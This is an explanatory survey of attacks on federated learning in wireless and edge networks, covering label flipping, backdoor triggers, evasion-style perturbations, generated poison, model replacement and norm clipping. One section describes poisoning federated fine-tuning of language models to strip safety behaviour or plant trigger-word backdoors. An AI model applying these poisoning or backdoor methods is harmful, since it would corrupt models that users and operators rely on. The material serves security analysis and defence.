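# Adversarial attacks on distributed machine learning in wireless and edge networks

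## How devices train a model together, and where an attacker can interfere

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data spread over many devices. Phones, sensors, vehicles and base stations each train a copy of the model on their own data and send off the resulting parameters, the numbers that define the model, to be combined with those from other devices. The raw data never leave the device. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), and proposed the method for data too private or too bulky to copy into a data centre, such as photos and typed text. Google later used it in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in its QuickType keyboard and "Hey Siri" voice classifier (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, 2019). Engineers have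 since proposed it for many edge networks, in which the computing happens on or near the devices that collect the data.

An attacker can exploit this design because whoever runs the training has no access to the data behind the parameters and so cannot easily check them. When the parameters are sent by radio, anyone nearby with a transmitter can also interfere with them. Almost all the evidence on such attacks comes from simulation. Wan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, knew of no widely reported case of the attacks they surveyed being used against a real wireless system.

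### One round of federated averaging

In each round of training, a server picks a sample of the available devices and sends them the current model. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is either its new parameters or their difference from the old ones. The server combines the updates into the model for the next round, usually without waiting for the slowest devices.

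The formula that combines the updates is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues used an average weighted by data size, which they called federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ are the parameters of device $k$ after local training in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on that device, and $n$ is the total number of examples on all devices taking part in the round.

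Suppose three devices, holding 100, 300 and 600 examples, train a model with a single parameter, currently 0.50. After local training they return 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55. Each value is weighted by its device's share of the examples (0.1, 0.3 and 0.6), so the new value is 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.33 = 0.51.

Suppose an attacker controls the smallest device. If it sends 5.0 instead of 0.60, the average rises to 0.95. If it sends −4.5, the average falls to zero. A device with weight $p$ moves the average by $p$ times whatever it adds to its own update, and the formula doesn't limit that addition, so even a device with a thousandth of the data can push the model anywhere. An attacker can also exploit the weights. In the system described in *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?* (Wang, Sahay and Brinton, 2023), each device sends the server its own data size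 along with its parameters. If the small device sent its usual 0.60 but claimed 9,100 examples, its weight would rise from 0.1 to 0.91 and the average would become 0.59.

Robust aggregation rules limit how far a minority of updates can shift the result, but they are uncommon in practice. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 federated learning platforms from industry and academia and listed such a rule for only three.

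Devices usually take many training steps between uploads. If each device took only one step, using all its local data, averaging parameters would give the same result as averaging gradients, the directions in which each device would adjust the model. Extra local steps reduce communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with them than with the single-step version. Averaging still works after these extra steps because every device starts the round from the same model. When they averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points, the result performed poorly, but when the networks shared a starting point, the average performed better than either one. Starting from the same model also affects security, because every participating device, compromised or not, holds a copy of the current model.

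### How edge networks differ from data centres

In a data centre, the operator can shuffle the training data so that each machine holds a fair sample. In an edge network, the data stay on the devices that collected them, and their distribution differs from device to device. Researchers call such data heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, distinguish differences in labels, in features and in quantity. For example, one phone may hold mostly photos of dogs, another may hold photos of the same subjects taken with a worse camera, and a third may hold very few photos.

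Devices in a radio network also differ in the quality of their receivers, the kinds of signal they pick up, and how noisy those signals are, as *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers* (Wang, Sahay and colleagues, 2023) notes. An uncompromised device with a poor receiver can therefore return parameters far from those of the other devices, much as an attacker's device would. This is a problem for any defence that discards outliers, because removing honest devices with noisy data increases the attacker's share of the remaining average.

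Devices and their connections are also weak and unreliable. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, from phones that take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Radio links also fade, meaning that the strength of the received signal varies as the device moves and as reflections reinforce or cancel one another. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to drop out. In their typical application, the server picks 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of at least a million, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, so most devices take part once or never. Experiments on wireless networks are often much smaller. The main simulations of Wang, Sahay and Brinton use ten devices, all of which take part in every round, so a compromised device has far more opportunities to interfere than it would among a million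 phones.

### Three ways to combine the updates

In the standard arrangement, each device uploads its update separately, so the server can compare the updates, reject some or change their weights before averaging. Most defences rely on this access to individual updates.

Over-the-air aggregation does without separate uploads. All devices transmit their updates at the same moment as analog radio signals, and the waves add up on the way to the server. In *Over-the-Air Federated Learning with Privacy Protection via Correlated Additive Perturbations* (2022) the server receives

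$$y = \sqrt{\eta}\,\sum_k g_k + z,$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient from device $k$, $\eta$ a scaling factor for transmit power and $z$ the channel noise. One transmission slot serves all the devices, however many there are. But the server gets only the sum, so it has no individual updates to compare.

Training can also run without a server. Each device exchanges models with a few neighbours, averages its own model with theirs and continues training. Over time the models become more alike. Avent and colleagues treat this as a separate field and reserve the term "federated learning" for arrangements with a server, though many authors now call it decentralized federated learning. No participant holds all the updates, so each device has to assess its neighbours' models from the few it receives.

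### What an attacker controls, wants and knows

An attacker may work from inside the training through a compromised device. *PCDM* (2026), which proposes an attack on wireless federated learning, assumes that the attacker has physically captured a device, subverted its software, or impersonated a legitimate one. According to *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), such an attacker can read the shared model, alter the local data, change training settings such as the learning rate, replace the update outright, and coordinate with other compromised devices. A device that may send anything at all is called Byzantine, a term from research on unreliable computer systems.

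An attacker who takes no part in the training can still listen to the devices' transmissions, jam them with noise, or add a carefully shaped signal to what a receiver picks up. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), the added signal makes one or more receivers misclassify a legitimate transmission.

A dishonest server is the most powerful attacker because it can change the model directly. It can also read each device's update unless the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Avent and colleagues exclude this attacker from their analysis of attacks on the model, reasoning that the problem looks much the same in a data centre.

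Some attackers want to cause general damage by making the model worse at everything. Others want a targeted error, such as making the model mistake one particular class for another while its overall accuracy stays high. A backdoor is narrower still, because the error appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Avent and colleagues give the example of training images of green cars with a small visual mark, all labelled "bird". The trained model classifies ordinary cars correctly but labels marked ones as birds. The trigger can also be a feature already in the image, such as the car's green colour, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the input. Researchers measure targeted errors and backdoors by the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker wants. General damage appears as lost accuracy, which the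 operator is more likely to notice.

How much an attacker knows about the model depends on the attacker's position in the network. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has the model's parameters and black-box if not. An attacker who controls a compromised device has nearly white-box access, because the server sends the device the model in every round it joins, though that copy becomes outdated between those rounds.

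Researchers disagree more about whether the attacker also knows the other devices' updates, which some of the strongest attacks need. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest device before crafting its own update, and might then miss the deadline. Wan and colleagues in effect reply that radio is a broadcast medium, so a compromised device can overhear its neighbours' uploads. Even if the attacker can decode what it overhears, an attack that needs every update must still wait for the slowest device, so the objection largely holds for such attacks. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) avoids the issue by assuming that compromised devices share a goal but never communicate, and have no access to other updates or to the server's defences.

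An attacker is limited by the number of devices it controls, how often they take part, and, for a radio attack, how much power it can transmit. Many experiments assume that 20% to 50% of devices are compromised and that a fixed number of them join every round. Chen and colleagues calculate what an attacker would need to meet such assumptions. If the server picks ten of 100 devices at random each round, they find that the attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance of at least four compromised devices in a round. The number falls to 69 if the server always picks ten different devices. They also put the chance of a given device being in five consecutive rounds at only one in 100,000.

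An attacker who controls several devices faces less difficulty than that second figure suggests. With ten of the 100 devices, the attacker has at least one in about two-thirds of rounds, and the chance of having at least one in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%. For an attack that needs only one device at a time, a modest number of compromised devices gives fairly steady access to a small network, but the same access to a large network requires compromising thousands.

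### Data poisoning, model poisoning and evasion

In data poisoning, the attacker changes a device's training data, for example by swapping labels or distorting inputs, and then lets the normal training program run. The harmful update is therefore one that honest training on the altered data would produce. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself before the device sends it, so the update need not match any data. Model poisoning is more powerful, and Avent and colleagues observe that a defence which held against a well-informed model-poisoning attacker would also hold against data poisoning. But a data-poisoning attacker may need access only to the stored data or to whatever a sensor records.

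Evasion happens after training. The attacker leaves the model alone and perturbs an input so that the model misclassifies it. Papers sometimes mix up these categories. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) notes that evasion is sometimes classed as data poisoning because both involve manipulated data. Wang, Sahay and Brinton add perturbations designed for evasion to the training data on compromised devices and call this model poisoning, although it is data poisoning by the definitions above. Their equations also let a compromised device multiply its trained parameters by a factor $\alpha$ before sending them, which would be model poisoning, but they set $\alpha = 1$ in all their experiments.

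### Signal classification, the usual test case

In many experiments on wireless networks, a neural network has to identify the modulation of a received radio signal, which is the way the transmitter varies the wave's amplitude, phase or frequency to carry information. BPSK switches the wave between two phases and QPSK among four, while QAM16 uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase. According to *Federated Self-Supervised Modulation Classification under Non-IID and Imbalanced Data* (Akram, Chen and Vikalo, 2025), a radio that can recognise modulation types automatically can adapt to interference and find free spectrum. Federated training suits the task because the raw recordings are large.

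The network's input is a short series of I/Q samples. Each sample is a pair of numbers, in-phase and quadrature, that together fix the wave's amplitude and phase at one instant. The standard model of a received signal, in the notation of Wang, Sahay and Brinton, is

$$r = \sqrt{\rho}\,H s + n.$$

The vector $s$ holds the transmitted samples, $H$ is a diagonal matrix of channel coefficients that scale and rotate each sample on its way to the receiver, and $n$ is random Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), $\rho$, is signal power divided by noise power. Engineers usually give it in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At 0 dB the signal and noise have equal power, at 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at −20 dB it has one hundredth.

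RadioML 2016.10a is a common source of data. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, describe it as 220,000 computer-generated signals, each 128 I/Q samples long, covering 11 modulation types at 20 noise levels from −20 to 18 dB, with 1,000 signals per type and noise level. Wang, Sahay and Brinton name the same dataset but report 60,000 signals of ten types at 10 dB. It should contain only 10,000 such signals, so they probably used a larger release.

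An attacker who wants to fool such a classifier looks for the weakest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the network's answer, within a power limit $P$. Finding the exact answer is hard, because a neural network is highly nonlinear. The usual shortcut is to treat the loss, the number that measures how wrong the network's output is, as if it changed in a straight line near the input. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Adding $\delta$ then raises the loss by about $\delta \cdot g$, and among all perturbations of power $P$ the one that raises it most points along $g$:

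$$\delta = \sqrt{P}\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}.$$

Dividing $g$ by its length leaves only its direction, and $\sqrt{P}$ sets the power. To push the network towards a particular wrong label, the attacker takes the gradient of the loss for that label and subtracts instead of adding.

Random noise of the same power has much less effect because it points in no particular direction. For an input of 256 numbers (128 pairs), its typical component along $g$ is only a sixteenth as large.

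Wang, Sahay and Brinton call this formula the fast gradient sign method, as do other papers on radio signals, although it doesn't use the sign of the gradient. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave that name to $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which moves every input value up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$. This is the best step under a linear approximation of the loss when the limit applies to each value separately, as with the brightness of pixels. A transmitter has a limit on total power, so the normalised gradient is the better choice. If $g = (3, 4)$ and $P = 1$, the normalised gradient gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ and raises the loss by 5, while the sign method at equal power gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and raises it by 4.95. The gap can be much wider when a few values dominate the gradient. Sadeghi and Larsson call the normalised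 version the "fast gradient method", and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) uses "Fast Gradient L2".

The formula assumes that the attacker has the model, knows the exact input and can align the perturbation with it sample by sample. A compromised device that perturbs its own stored training data meets all three conditions, but an outside transmitter initially meets none, and its perturbation must also cross a radio channel before reaching the classifier.

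Sadeghi and Larsson proposed measuring a perturbation's strength by the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), its power divided by the noise power. In decibels, the PNR equals the perturbation-to-signal ratio plus the SNR. If the SNR is 10 dB and the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power (−10 dB), the PNR is 0 dB and the perturbation is as strong as the noise. They suggested treating perturbations with a PNR up to 0 dB as nearly imperceptible, since they would not stand out from the noise. Wang, Sahay and Brinton also describe their perturbations as imperceptible, but use PNRs of 6.7 and 8.1 dB at an SNR of 10 dB. At those levels, the perturbations are about 5 and 6.5 times as strong as the noise and have roughly half and two-thirds of the signal's power.

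## Poisoned training data on compromised devices

When a device trains on poisoned data, the server averages its update with those from the other devices. The harm that remains after averaging depends largely on whether the honest devices hold data that contradict the poisoned examples.

### Label flipping

The simplest attack changes only the labels. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) had each compromised device relabel all its images of one class as another, for example every dog as a cat. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or the other devices' data, and relabelling takes almost no computing power.

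Once the labels are flipped, the model trains on them as usual. A classifier gives an image a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step changes the score of class $c$ in proportion to $y_c - p_c$, where $p_c$ is the model's probability for that class, and $y_c$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class. Suppose the model gives a photo of a dog a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat". With the correct label, the step raises the dog score by 0.3 units and lowers the cat score by 0.2. With the label flipped to "cat", it lowers the dog score by 0.7 and raises the cat score by 0.8. The flipped label causes larger changes because the model gave it a lower probability than the correct one.

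If a share $q$ of such photos carry the flipped label, the pushes cancel out at $p_{\text{dog}} = 1 - q$. With 10% flipped, the model settles at a dog probability of about 0.9 for a typical dog photo and still classifies it correctly. A much smaller share of flipped labels is enough to make it misclassify photos that could pass for either animal.

Tolpegin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, with 50 devices holding identically distributed data. The server picked five devices in each of 200 rounds. Without an attack, the model recognised about 69% of the dogs. That figure fell by 8 points with 10% of devices compromised, by 25 points with 20%, and to zero with 40%. Random selection helps the attacker below the 50% tipping point given by the formula alone, because when 20 of the 50 devices are compromised, they make up a majority of the five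 in 31% of rounds.

The attack barely changes overall accuracy. When the model misclassified every dog, its accuracy across all ten classes had fallen only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The attacker can't easily predict which pair of classes will work best. The unpoisoned model often mistook dogs for cats and rarely mistook aeroplanes for birds, yet relabelling aeroplanes as birds did more damage than relabelling dogs as cats in most of the CIFAR-10 tests.

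The harm also fades quickly, because honest devices keep training the model on correctly labelled images of dogs. When Tolpegin and colleagues stopped the poisoning after round 75, the final model was about as good as one that had never been attacked. When they started it at round 75, the outcome depended heavily on the last few rounds. The final model recognised 57.5% of dogs if at least one compromised device took part in the last round, and 73.1% if none did. An attacker therefore has to keep poisoning until training ends, and benefits if its devices are available more often than honest ones, for instance because it keeps its phones plugged in and on wi-fi.

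Flipped labels change the update's parameters that feed the output for the flipped class in a way that correct labels don't. Tolpegin and colleagues reduced those parameters to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the updates vary most, and the compromised devices formed a separate cluster. The identically distributed data made this easier by keeping the honest updates close together.

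### Backdoors

Updates from honest devices do much less to counteract a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds a small white square to 50 of the 500 photos on a device and labels those 50 "bird". Training minimises the average loss over all 500 photos, so the 450 unchanged ones preserve the model's normal behaviour. The marked photos have only the square in common, and the easiest way to fit them is to learn that a square means "bird". No honest device holds photos with the square, so no honest update directly counteracts this association.

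The attacker has to choose how much of the data to poison. Averaging dilutes the backdoor if the attacker marks too few photos, but marking too many makes the device's update stand out or lowers the model's accuracy on unmarked photos. Wan and colleagues judge backdoors made by data poisoning to be weaker and easier to remove than those made by model poisoning, which takes more resources.

Backdoors can last long after the attack stops. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, attackers controlling 10% of the devices poisoned two text models for 200 rounds. The attack success rate was still above 95% after another 200 rounds of honest training. Those attackers also replaced the model in their updates, so the experiment combines data poisoning with model poisoning and probably overstates the effect of poisoned data alone. The contrast with label flipping would still make sense if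 honest data counteract flipped labels but barely affect the model's response to a trigger.

An attacker with several devices can split the trigger among them in a distributed backdoor attack. One device might train on photos with only the top edge of the square and another on photos with only the left edge, all labelled "bird". The averaged model learns to associate each piece with the label, and the attacker later gives it a photo with the complete square. No device holds the full trigger, and each contributes a smaller change to the model. When devices train without a server, a backdoor must also spread from neighbour to neighbour.

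### Evasion perturbations as training data

Wang, Sahay and Brinton left the labels correct and changed the signals. In each round, a compromised device receives the current model and calculates the perturbation to each stored signal that most increases the model's loss. It then adds these perturbations and trains on the altered signals.

Correctly labelled data can do harm if the perturbation moves signals across the classifier's boundary. Suppose a classifier separates two signal types by a single number, with type A at −1, type B at +1 and the boundary at 0. The perturbation moves each signal towards the other type. If it moves them by 0.5, A sits at −0.5 and B at +0.5, so the old boundary still works and training on these signals does little damage. If it moves them by 1.5, A sits at +0.5 and B at −0.5. A model that fits those signals must classify positive numbers as A and negative numbers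 as B, so it misclassifies every clean signal.

Training on perturbed inputs is also a standard defence against evasion, known as adversarial training. Strong perturbations are known to make the trained model worse on clean inputs, and Wang and colleagues exploit this side effect. Honest devices counteract the attack with clean signals, but the attacker recalculates the perturbations every round to suit the current model.

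In the main experiment, ten devices shared 45,000 training signals of ten modulation types from RadioML2016.10a, all at an SNR of 10 dB. The server tested the model on another 15,000. Three of the ten devices started training on perturbed signals after round 25. Wang and colleagues compared this attack with random Gaussian noise of the same power and with label flipping. They ran all three attacks with identical data distributions, where every device held all ten types, and with heterogeneous data, where each held only three.

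The table shows the accuracy, in points, lost to each attack by the end of training. Wang and colleagues report the losses for their own attack and its margins over the other two, so the last two columns are approximate values calculated by subtraction.

| Data on devices | PNR | Gradient-based perturbation | Random noise | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical distributions | 8.1 dB | over 31 | 14 | 5 |
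| Identical distributions | 6.7 dB | over 23 | 8 | 7 |
| Heterogeneous | 8.1 dB | over 17 | 13 | 4 |
| Heterogeneous | 6.7 dB | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Label flipping doesn't depend on the PNR, so its two figures for identical distributions should match. They are 5 and 7, and the difference gives an idea of how precise the reported margins are.

The gradient-based attack did the most damage in every comparison, but random noise also did a lot. With strong perturbations and heterogeneous data, noise lowered accuracy by 13 points, and using the gradient lowered it by only about 4 more. The comparison with label flipping is somewhat unfair because flipping a fixed set of labels damages only those classes, and averaging accuracy over all ten, as the table does, can hide severe damage to one class.

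The loss grew roughly in proportion to the number of compromised devices. At 8.1 dB with identical data distributions, one compromised device out of ten caused a loss of 11 points. The loss from four compromised devices fell from over 30 points in a network of ten to about 10 points in a network of 25. With heterogeneous data, it fell from about 22 points to 2.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect on heterogeneous data to the fact that a compromised device can perturb only the types it holds. If each device draws three of the ten types at random, the chance that none of the three compromised devices holds a given type is $0.7^3$, about 34%, so on average around a third of the types are not poisoned. This can't be the whole explanation, since compromised devices still hold about 30% of the training data. But the poison falls on fewer types, and more poison adds little once the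 model already gets a type wrong.

Heterogeneous data don't always protect a model. *PCDM* also tests older attacks, including label flipping. Flipping labels on 30% of devices lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 3.4 points when the devices' data had identical distributions and by 4.8 points when the distributions were heterogeneous. In the heterogeneous test, devices held uneven mixtures of classes, a milder difference than holding only three of ten classes.

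Wang and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, despite the high PNRs. If the perturbation counts as noise, the stronger one lowers the SNR of the stored recording from 10 dB to about 1.3 dB, and the weaker one lowers it to about 2.5 dB. Anyone who estimated the noise level in the stored signals could see that something was wrong. The published plots show only that the perturbation looks much like random noise of the same power. It might pass unnoticed among recordings that are already noisy, but every signal in the experiment was at 10 dB.

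The claim would matter if somebody inspected the data. Wang and colleagues assume that the server could ask devices for samples of their training data, but federated learning exists largely so that devices don't have to share it. As *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, an attacker in federated learning doesn't even need plausible labels, because the victim never sees the data. The server does see the update, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether a detector would flag it. The same group's later defence, USD-FL, examines the models that devices send.

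The attack also needs more access than label flipping. An attacker with access only to stored files couldn't recalculate every perturbation against each new model. An attacker who can run code that does this on the device could probably alter the update directly, so the main reason to poison the data instead would be to avoid detection.

### Generated poison

Two attacks from 2026 replace a compromised device's real images with synthetic ones to make its updates look more like those of honest devices.

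*PCDM* uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in many small steps. The attacker trains one on the device's own images, then deliberately degrades its output. The model generates each image in about 20 large steps instead of the usual 1,000, which leaves it unfinished. The attacker also mixes in a random "poisoning vector" whose mean and spread control how far the images drift from real ones. Each image keeps the label of the class it imitates. The device then trains on vague, slightly wrong examples of every class, and its update pulls the shared model towards features that work less well on real images.

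The experiments used 100 devices, of which the server picked 20 in each of 200 rounds. With 30% of devices compromised and identical data distributions, PCDM reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76.3% to 71.7%, while label flipping, which needs no generator, reduced it to 72.9%. The gap between the two attacks was much larger on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, where PCDM reduced accuracy from 55.7% to 37.3% and label flipping reduced it to 46.7%. VagueGAN, an older generator, came close to PCDM there, at 39.4%, and did more damage in several tests, including the one with heterogeneous CIFAR-100 data and 30% of devices compromised (35.1% against 37.2%).

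The stronger argument for PCDM is that its updates are harder to detect. In two-dimensional plots, updates from label flipping are separate from the honest ones. VagueGAN's updates fall among the honest ones but cluster too tightly, because generators of its kind tend to produce images with little variety. PCDM's updates spread out about as much as honest updates do.

*PCDM* reports more mixed results than its conclusion, that the attack poses a substantial threat to every defence tested, suggests. With 30% of devices compromised, the accuracy of a larger CIFAR-100 model fell from 66.0% to 55.3% under plain averaging, but only from 64.0% to 61.2% under LASA, a robust aggregation rule that filters updates layer by layer. LASA helped much less on CIFAR-10, where accuracy still fell by 6 points.

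Generating 3,000 CIFAR-10 images took 211 seconds and about 3.4 GB of memory on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. A sensor or an ordinary phone would take far longer, if it could run the generator at all. The attacker could train the generator elsewhere and send it to the compromised devices, as *PCDM* suggests, but would then need a link to them.

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) targets a single error instead. It uses a conditional generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images for a requested label and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The attacker trains the discriminator to accept real images of the source class, such as rusted power-line fittings, as genuine examples of the target class. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator accepts, so it makes source-class images when given the target label,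 and each new image is therefore mislabelled.

This attack is label flipping with imperfect copies of real images, and it seems to work better because the copies are imperfect. When Liu and colleagues trained the generator too briefly, the images lacked the features of the source class and the attack was weak. When they trained it too long, the images became nearly identical to real ones and the success rate fell, which they attribute to the conflict with honest devices' correctly labelled images. In their test on material textures, 200 training iterations worked best.

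Liu and colleagues simulated 20 devices, with ten taking part in each round and 40% of them compromised, on three sets of industrial images. Their attack had an average success rate of 83.97%, which was 15.57 to 30.8 points higher than the rates of three earlier attacks. The abstract mistakenly gives 83.97% as the margin over those attacks. Average accuracy on the main task fell by less than 9 points, compared with more than 20 under the earlier attacks.

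PoiCGAN also held up better against defences. FLAME, which clusters updates and adds noise to them, cut label flipping to an 8.7% success rate on the power-line images but left PoiCGAN at 56.5%. The gap is wide, but the exact rates are unreliable because they represent only 2 and 13 images out of 23. Liu and colleagues tested each defence on a different dataset, so their results don't show which defence was best. The attacker also controlled 40% of the devices, and gaining control of that many would be the main obstacle in most real networks.

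### Poisoned fine-tuning of language models

In federated fine-tuning, devices adapt a pretrained language model. They usually freeze its parameters and train a small set of additional ones, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a Llama 2 model with about 6.7 billion parameters, this can mean training fewer than 17 million. The same attacks work on these smaller updates.

Undoing a model's safety training may be the easiest harm to cause. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary chat logs from honest devices and harmful material from compromised ones. They then had a language model grade its answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The safety score fell from 75.8 with no compromised devices to 20.8 with 20% compromised and 7.7 with half. The model's score on general questions rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.3, so an operator who tracked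 only usefulness would have seen no warning. Ordinary chat logs probably contain few refusals of harmful requests, so the honest devices probably supplied little data to counteract the poison.

Training data on a device can be poisoned without an attacker. *FedDetox* (2026) describes honest users whose chat logs or saved web pages contain toxic text they don't know about. Training on that text makes the model more likely to produce similar text.

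Other goals are harder for attackers to reach. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested attacks meant to make a model refuse to discuss chosen subjects. With 10% of devices compromised, the model refused less than 10% of the time, whether the attackers poisoned the data or the updates.

Backdoors in language models use words as triggers. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of backdoor on three models of about 7 billion parameters. Ten devices, up to four of them compromised, took part in all 20 rounds. The attackers also multiplied their updates by 1.2, so the attack was mostly but not purely data poisoning. Under plain averaging, backdoors meant to produce negative answers succeeded 44% to 92% of the time on Llama 2, depending on the trigger, but only 7% to 38% of the time on Mistral 7B. Without the trigger, both models behaved normally in nearly every case.

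Backdoors meant to make Llama 2 comply with harmful requests succeeded 43% to 57% of the time with the trigger and 40% to 47% without it. The poisoned data had apparently weakened the model's refusals in general, not just for the attacker.

The compromised devices could be identified by how similar their updates were. They were all training the model to respond to the same trigger, while honest devices had varied data and so sent varied updates. VagueGAN's updates also resemble one another, though for a different reason. A defence that flags only updates far from the rest could miss both attacks.

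An attacker may be able to poison training data without compromising any device. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assume that the attacker plants poisoned examples in public or crowdsourced data, which honest devices then use. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Llama 2, for 100 rounds on question-answering data spread over ten devices. The trigger was either the word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "cf".

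When 10% of the data on each of the ten devices was poisoned, the backdoor worked 93% to more than 99% of the time. With only 2% poisoned, it still worked more than 70% of the time, and ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Concentrating the poison on fewer devices was less effective. With 10% of the data poisoned on a single device, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time, and with four such devices it worked more than 60% of the time. If the devices held equal amounts of data, those four had twice as much poisoned data in total as all ten had at 2% each.

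Spreading the poison across many devices works because averaging dilutes a lone attacker's influence but preserves a change that many devices share. If a share $\rho$ of devices all push the model in a common direction $b$, the average contains $\rho b$, however many devices there are. Unrelated differences between $n$ devices partly cancel out and shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the defences Krum, which looks for the updates closest to the others, and FreqFed, which compares the frequency content of updates. Both kept the attack's success rate near zero while fewer than half the devices held poisoned data. Beyond half, both failed because most updates were poisoned and the clean ones became the outliers.

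## Aggregation rules that limit outlying updates

An attacker who can alter an update directly doesn't need poisoned data. Suppose ten devices have equal weight in the average, one parameter of the current model is 2.0, and the attacker wants it to be 5.0. Averaging divides each update by ten, so the compromised device sends +30 to produce the +3.0 change. If each of the other nine devices sends +0.01, the parameter ends the round at 5.009. The same multiplication works on every parameter at once, so a single device can replace the whole model with one the attacker trained.

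Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced this attack and called it model replacement. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write the compromised device's update as

$$\Delta w = b\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad b = \frac{\sum_k n_k}{\eta\, n_1},$$

where $w_t$ is the current model, $w^*$ the attacker's model, $n_k$ the data size of device $k$ (the attacker's is device 1), and $\eta$ a factor by which the server scales the averaged update. With ten equal devices and $\eta = 1$, the boost $b$ is 10. The attacker has to know or guess this number, though a bad guess only weakens the attack: a boost of 5 would move the model halfway. The attack works best near the end of training, when the honest updates have become too small to disturb the result.

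In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, one compromised device taking part in one round caused the model to make the attacker's chosen error 100% of the time. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight compromised devices achieved a 50% success rate, while attackers who only poisoned data needed 400 devices to reach the same rate.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement less realistic than slow poisoning, because the attacker needs more control over the device and must wait until the model has nearly converged. Waiting is probably the smaller obstacle. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, devices keep updating a federated model after it has converged, so an attacker who waits will get a chance to replace it.

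Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one device can make any fixed weighted sum of updates take any value, provided its own weight isn't zero. Choosing different weights for the average therefore doesn't help. A robust rule has to treat each update according to how it compares with the others, or at least according to its size.

The rules below are easiest to compare on a small example in which five devices send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −20 for a single parameter. The values from the four honest devices average 1.075, but including the attacker's −20 changes the average to −3.14.

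### Norm clipping

The simplest rule shortens any update that is too long. The length, or norm, of an update $u$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server picks a limit $M$ and replaces $u$ with

$$\frac{u}{\max(1,\ \lVert u \rVert / M)},$$

which leaves short updates alone and scales long ones down to length $M$. With a limit of 2, the −20 in the example becomes −2 and the average is 0.46. The model now moves in the right direction, but less than half as far as it should.

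Clipping doesn't require the server to know how many devices are compromised, and the server only has to read each update once. When updates are clipped to a magnitude of at most $M$, each of $m$ equally weighted devices can contribute at most $M/m$ to the average, so the possible harm grows steadily with the number of attackers, without a sudden jump at some threshold. But clipping doesn't limit a device's weight, so a device that overstates its data size still gains influence unless the server caps or ignores reported sizes.

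Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 devices per round and one attacker in every round. The attacker wanted the model to read the 7s written by certain people as 1s. Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the limit $M$, so it could keep its change to the model within $M/30$ and then multiply it by 30 without the server clipping it.

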